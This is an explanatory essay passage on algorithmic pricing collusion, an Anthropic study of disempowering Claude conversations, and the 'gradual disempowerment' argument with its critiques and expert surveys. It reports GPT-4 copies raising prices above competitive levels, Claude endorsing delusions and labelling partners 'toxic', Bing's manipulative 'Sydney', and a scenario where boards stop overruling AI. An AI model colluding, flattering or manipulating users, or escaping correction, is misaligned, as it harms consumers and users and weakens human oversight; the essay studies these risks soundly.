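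Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for this effect in Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Nobody published a list of the stations that used it, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden shifts in how a station set its prices, such as changing them more times a day or responding faster to rivals, according to a summary with the same title by two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023). About 20% of stations showed at least two such shifts within four weeks.

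Stations that buy software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted software to predict whether a particular station would, because a head office's decision is less likely to depend on conditions at one station.

Adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, but not at stations without local competitors. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and then by almost 40%. In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) examined places with exactly two stations. They found no change when one adopted and a rise of nearly 30%, or 3.4 cents a litre, when both did. The size of the effect depends on the method and sample, but in both versions, margins in these small markets rose only when every station adopted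 the software.

If the software were simply better at predicting demand, a station with no rivals should have gained too. In the draft, margins also started rising only about a year after adoption, which fits programs gradually learning not to undercut each other. Where every station had adopted the software, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately but no more likely to follow a price rise. The researchers had no direct evidence of wrongdoing by any company and couldn't tell whether competing stations used the same software.

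The software has a goal in the sense used here, because it keeps adjusting prices to raise profit, but people gave it that goal. No station owner needed to order an end to competition, and owners had little reason to object when margins rose. The owners of the five video sites, by contrast, all disliked the result of competing. The station owners gained while drivers paid more for fuel, so the owners' interests are enough to explain why the software stayed in use.

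The people who sell pricing software may understand its effects well. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) quotes an executive at RealPage, which provides such software to American landlords. Asked about the software's role in a 14.5% rise in Nashville rents, he answered, "I think it's driving it, quite honestly." Lawsuits accused landlords of using the software to coordinate rents. In November 2025, RealPage agreed to a proposed settlement with the US Department of Justice that would stop its software from using competitors' current private data to set rents.

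Language models can produce high prices with much less training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms. They instructed each copy to pursue long-run profit and didn't mention cooperating with rivals, but prices rose above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. When they included in the instructions that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. Firms can therefore influence prices through seemingly innocent wording, and an investigator who read the instructions would find no agreement to fix prices.

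That is a problem for the law, because competition authorities usually look for communication between firms. Clark and Ershov say that in most countries a firm wouldn't break the law just by independently adopting pricing software. They suggest that authorities test programs in simulated markets and flag those that respond to price cuts in ways that keep prices high. The tests would need care, since ordinary competitors match price cuts too. Germany's Monopolies Commission has suggested that, if the evidence of harm grows, firms accused of breaking competition law might have to prove that their algorithms didn't contribute. Robodebt, by contrast, placed the burden of proof on the people affected by the algorithm.

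### Asking an assistant what to do

Drivers can't opt out of a local market where software sets every price, but people who ask an AI assistant to make a decision for them do so voluntarily. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how often this might harm them. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and the sample was 1.5 million conversations with its assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025.

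The researchers define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Taking advice or losing a skill doesn't meet this definition by itself. A sailor who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars can still go where she wants.

A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the study mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. The potential for distorted beliefs was moderate if Claude endorsed a questionable belief, and severe if it confirmed a delusion. For actions, it was moderate if someone regularly handed over significant decisions, and severe if they did so in many parts of life. Claude models rated the transcripts and also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as expressions of regret.

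| | Severe potential | Moderate or severe potential | Signs of actual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 0.076% | about 0.5% | 0.048% |
| Delegated value judgments | 0.01–0.076% | about 0.5% | None found |
| Delegated actions | 0.01–0.076% | about 0.9% | 0.018% |

The middle column is a rough calculation from the number of conversations the researchers grouped for closer study. Moderate or severe potential of at least one kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software. At 100 million conversations a day, a severe rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 daily conversations that could seriously distort someone's beliefs.

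In some of these conversations, Claude told people that strangers were stalking them, or declared a partner "toxic" after hearing one side of the story. In others, it wrote romantic messages that people apparently sent unchanged. Some regretted sending them and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Their regret is evidence of divergence as defined at the start, because they judged themselves worse off. People who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept believing them, so their own judgment at the time wouldn't have revealed the harm.

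To find out whether users liked such conversations, the researchers examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share of positive ratings was above average for conversations with moderate or severe potential and for those in which people had apparently adopted false beliefs. It was well below average for conversations with signs that someone had acted against their values, probably because many of those signs were expressions of regret.

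If a company trained its assistant on such ratings, the training could select for agreeing with users' delusions, much as a video site's trials could select for alarming videos. The researchers tested this with a *preference model*, which scores answers during training. They had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, then picked the answers that the preference model scored highest. The share of disempowering answers changed little. The preference model's scores therefore didn't strongly favour the behaviour, but training on them wouldn't have removed it either.

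Between late 2024 and late 2025, potential for disempowerment became more common in the conversations that users rated. Newer models may have contributed, but people may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started rating conversations.

The study also covers only one company's product and looks at each conversation separately, so it misses anyone who regretted a decision later and didn't tell Claude. The researchers therefore think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low. They report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so the model and the human could still have often disagreed about whether a case was moderate or severe.

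Users took part in giving up these decisions. They usually asked for the verdicts and scripts, and they could have closed the chat at any time. That gave them real control, but it is little use to someone who doesn't realise the assistant has misled them. Anthropic can change how it trains Claude, though it also benefits when users are pleased with their conversations. The researchers published their rating instructions so that others could repeat the study on different assistants, but outsiders would need access to the conversations, which the companies control.

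## The argument that AI will gradually disempower people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as they hand more decisions to AI. Each handover could look sensible to whoever made it, and no AI would have to deceive anyone or seize power. Someone who regrets following an AI assistant's advice can stop asking for it, but she has less choice if her employer, bank and government have all handed their decisions to AI.

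Their argument has six claims.

1. Large social systems, such as economies and governments, serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence these systems in two ways. They act deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and they also matter because the systems need their labour and thinking.
3. If the systems come to need people less, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
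4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence over one can weaken people's influence over the rest.
6. If all of them drift away from what people want, people could end up unable to control resources or, in the worst case, to feed themselves.

### Whether being needed protects people

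Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. These figures overlap because the first measures spending and the second measures income. Kulveit and colleagues use them to show that the economy mostly consists of people producing things for other people. A café sells the coffee its customers like because they have money to spend, and most of them have money because an employer needs their work.

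History gives mixed support to the idea that being needed protects people. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved people's labour, yet treated them brutally for generations. This dependence gave the owners a reason to keep enough enslaved people alive to work, much as in Haff's rule of provision, but not to give them what they wanted. Workers gain more from being needed when they can refuse to work.

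Retired people are a counterexample, because European governments don't need their labour but still pay them large pensions. Retired people vote, their children care about them, and younger workers expect to be old one day. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that working people pay for these pensions and want them to continue. If almost nobody worked, votes and affection alone would have to sustain this support, which no large society has tried.

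### Growing richer while losing influence

Earlier machines also replaced workers, but usually only in narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could both do such tasks and work out which ones need doing, so displaced workers would have fewer other jobs to move into.

Proponents of this argument expect employers to prefer AI, partly because a company can copy software in minutes, whereas training a specialist takes years. Employers also have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for AI. People may also prepare for automation before it arrives. If students expect software to read medical scans, fewer will train as radiologists, and hospitals will then need the software to make up for the shortage.

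*Relative disempowerment* is one of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues distinguish. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 of them in wages. AI then raises output to 1,000 units, but the share paid in wages falls from 60% to 10%. Workers are richer, since they now earn 100 units, but businesses have less reason to care what they want.

In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is growing. This could happen in the same example if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy. Entertainment might still be very cheap, but if housing, food and heating tripled in price, workers' 100 units would buy only as much of these necessities as 33 units did before, when workers earned 60.

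The example doesn't specify who receives the other 900 units. If they go to shareholders, some people have gained power over others, but AI has not gained any. The owners would also keep the legal right to replace their AI or switch it off. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how using this right could become expensive. In its scenario, a board overrules its AI, the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy, and the board learns not to interfere.

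But an owner who defers to good advice and gets richer has not obviously lost anything. People let fund managers invest their savings because they, too, expect to end up richer. The owner would be disempowered only if the AI stopped serving her aims and she could no longer overrule it without losing too much.

Kulveit and colleagues also cite an argument by Beren Millidge that owning capital doesn't secure power when technology changes quickly. The English landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. This gives today's shareholders good reason to worry about their position, but it is weaker evidence that people in general will lose power, because the aristocracy lost it to other people.

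### A state that lives on AI profits

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their people partly because they needed them to pay taxes and serve in the military. The following chain of events, with invented numbers, shows how AI could reverse this.

1. A government raises 100 units a year, 80 from workers and 20 from company profits. If a wave of strikes cuts workers' incomes and taxes by a quarter, it loses 20 units, a fifth of its budget. It therefore has a strong reason to keep workers healthy, educated and reasonably content.
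2. Companies replace most workers with AI. The government now raises 200 units, 190 from AI profits and 10 from workers. The same strikes would cost it 2.5 units, or just over 1% of its budget.
3. People who have lost their wages vote for a basic income. The government pays it, and most households now depend on the government more than the government depends on them.
4. Voters ask for limits on how much electricity data centres can use. Companies that provide half of the AI revenue threaten to leave. The government would lose 95 units, so it drops the plan.
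5. People protest, and the government sends automated police. During the Soviet coup of 1991, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. Machines would refuse such an order only if someone had designed them to.

In the third step, the basic income makes up for people's lost wages but leaves them more dependent on the state just as the state needs them less. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden," and it is their best example of how a loss in one area can weaken people in another.

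One objection is that a government that no longer needs people's taxes still needs their votes. Kulveit and colleagues reply with the example of *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army instead of bargaining with taxpayers. But Norway has had huge oil revenues since the 1970s and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that strong existing institutions can survive such a windfall.

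Political scientists also disagree about how much oil harms democracy. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data going back to 1800 and found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied that oil began to help autocrats only in the 1970s, when governments took over the industry from foreign companies. If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a great deal whether AI profits go directly to governments or to many separate owners.

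In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimate a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly. Tax revenue is only one of many possible causes of such a change, and the estimate covers them all.

### Culture without people

The argument about culture resembles Blackmore's point that an idea can't spread far if it kills the people who carry it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limit weakens if AI can also create, choose and pass on ideas. A harmful ideology could then keep spreading after it had ruined the people who believed in it.

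Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. People did most of the spreading, because they found Sydney fascinating, but the pattern also seems to spread partly because models reproduce it easily. Companies now usually adjust their products to suppress it.

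Human culture could also flourish while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but whose cultures are marginal in the countries where they live.

### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out the social mechanisms by which people interpret a change, organise against it and alter its course. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

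He also expects countries to respond to AI differently. The European Union's tradition of protecting workers may help it absorb job losses, and the Chinese Communist Party can restrict AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence that is "global and permanent", which is less likely if countries respond differently. But tight control of AI would keep power with the Party and wouldn't necessarily give Chinese citizens any more influence.

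Kulveit and colleagues offer mechanisms for gradual disempowerment, including competition between companies and a change in who pays taxes. Their account of resistance is much less developed. They argue that companies will use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that automated surveillance could stop protests early, but they don't explain why people would fail to act during the years before companies and governments became that powerful.

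Sahoo (2026) suggests in *Memetic Capture* that people notice when they lose a job or when their vote stops mattering, but may not notice when AI changes their culture, because culture shapes what they want. This could be true of some people, but as with Ellul's view of contented workers, any answer people give could be taken as evidence of harm. A fair test would be to record what people want before they start using an AI companion, for example, and later ask them which changes they welcome.

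Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance will succeed. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and he accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power. He also thinks events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before people suddenly rebelled. If he is right, the outcome is less predictable but not necessarily better.

### Competition and loyal AI

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose business to those that don't, as in Critch's story. They extend this to countries. If some countries limit AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence. In Dafoe's theory, the same competitive pressure spread muskets.

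The pressure to hand decisions to AI is stronger in some fields than in others. A trading firm that waits an hour for a manager's approval will miss its trades, but a court doesn't lose its cases to a faster court abroad. Schools, water companies and tax offices can also manage with decisions slower than a machine's. Governments could therefore keep people in charge of many important institutions at a noticeable but bearable cost to taxpayers. Keeping people in charge of military planning and finance would be much harder.

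Another objection is that loyal AI would solve the problem. 80,000 Hours gives this as a reason someone might not worry, since advanced AI could help people see the danger and avoid it. If every citizen had an AI that understood tax law and negotiated for them, citizens might have more influence than they do now. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose developing such AI delegates.

However, an AI that is loyal to its user is not necessarily good for everyone else. A landlord may use AI to raise rents while a tenant uses it to look for somewhere cheaper. If the landlord can pay for a better AI, the tenant ends up worse off even though both AIs are loyal. Loyal AI could also help the students in the TikTok study draft an agreement to leave the platform, but it wouldn't make them keep it.

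The argument also depends on the loss being permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegating decisions doesn't establish this, because people may still be able to replace the AI or change the rules. The argument therefore has to explain how every realistic way for people to regain control disappears.

AI might disempower people by eroding their skills. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that institutions will treat human judgment as a slow and expensive step, bypass it, and so lose the ability to exercise it. The Polish doctors who found fewer growths when working without AI after their hospitals had introduced it may be a small example. But a hospital can retrain its doctors as long as some people still know how to teach them. The loss becomes hard to reverse only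 after the last experienced teachers retire, which takes decades, so governments have time to act.

### What current data can show

Kulveit and colleagues describe the US labour share as having been stable for more than a century, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure for businesses outside farming fell from about 63% in 2000 to about 57% in 2016, and was about 54% in the third quarter of 2025. Most of this fall happened before companies could use language models. Economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions, dominant companies and earlier kinds of automation. A falling labour share fits the theory, but AI should not be credited with all of the decline.

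Rising wages wouldn't refute the theory either. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the work of economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow at first and then collapse shortly before machines can do every task. People in this model remain valuable for the tasks that machines can't yet do, and that value disappears with the last of those tasks. Wages would therefore give little early warning.

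How companies use AI may be more informative than whether they use it. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that some users have begun setting up agents that compare insurance plans, contact suppliers and negotiate contracts. David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the newspaper that "we are handing over more and more power to it". Letting AI negotiate a contract hands over more power than letting it draft an email, but a survey that asks only whether a company uses AI would count both the same way.

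The same problem arises when AI is used in AI research. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents wrote the new code, but people still chose the tests. Counting how much code AI writes would not show who chose the tests. Developers who can no longer tell whether a new model is an improvement have lost more control than developers who let AI write all the code but check the results themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures, such as AI's own share of GDP, how much money AI spends without supervision and the fraction of major company decisions that AI mostly makes. National accounts separate wages from profits but don't have a category for AI. Companies could also record how often managers overrule an AI and what that costs the company. If managers overruled it less often, there would be little to worry about if it was making fewer mistakes, but it would be good evidence for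 the theory if they still disagreed with it and overruling it had become too expensive.

### What experts expect

In 2022, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked technology experts whether, by 2035, companies would design AI systems so that people could easily control most of the technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Of the 540 who answered, 56% said no and 44% said yes. Pew published the results in 2023 and called the survey a non-scientific canvass because the respondents were not a random sample of experts.

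The wording also makes the result hard to interpret. People would have answered no if they expected companies to keep control for themselves or if they expected nobody to have control. Only the second expectation supports the idea that power will pass from people to AI.

AI Impacts, a research group, has asked AI researchers a more extreme question. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, describes the group's latest survey, carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal in 2023. About 10% responded, and the analysis covers 1,580 people.

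The researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the answers were at or below 1% and a quarter at or above 25%, so there was hardly a consensus.

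The question behind these figures combines gradual disempowerment with extinction and sudden takeovers, so the figures are not estimates of gradual disempowerment alone. A researcher who feared only an engineered virus could have given the same answer as one who agreed with Kulveit. Other answers are slightly more relevant. Around 70% of respondents said that AI-assisted control of populations by authoritarian governments deserved substantial or extreme concern, and a similar share said the same of growing inequality. Only 46% said so of powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

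People who worry about AI may also be more likely to answer a survey about it. In a discussion of the 2023 results titled *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calculated that if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, the true share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to such an outcome would be about 20%, not 40%. The same assumption would cut the 2024 figure from 51% to about 26%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey, reports that most groups responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about the groups AI Impacts could compare, but nobody knows the opinions of researchers who didn't reply.

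Small changes in wording can matter even more. Respondents in 2024 gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, which sounds almost the same, they gave 2098, 56 years later.

In 2024, 34% of respondents preferred slower global AI development and 34% preferred faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Opinions may have changed between the surveys, but part of the difference may come from the wording of the questions, which was not the same.

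*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about more specific risks, in three rounds in late 2025. The experts gave the centralisation of power a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical precautions, and they said the same of inequality and unemployment. But the study's examples of a catastrophe included a financial loss of over $100 billion, roughly 0.1% of the world's annual output, which could happen without people losing control of anything.

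These numbers are weak evidence about gradual disempowerment because nothing like it has happened before, so nobody has a record of predicting it well. Also, most of the researchers in AI Impacts' survey are experts in building AI, not in why governments grant rights or how companies lose control of their managers. Their answers do show that the idea is taken seriously by more than a small fringe.

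Forecasts of smaller steps are more useful because people can check them. Portfolio reports that experts on one forecasting panel expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10%. A similar panel could predict how much of a government's revenue will come from taxes on wages in 2035, or how many companies will let AI sign contracts without approval. If those forecasts proved accurate, the same experts' views on what happens next would deserve more weight.
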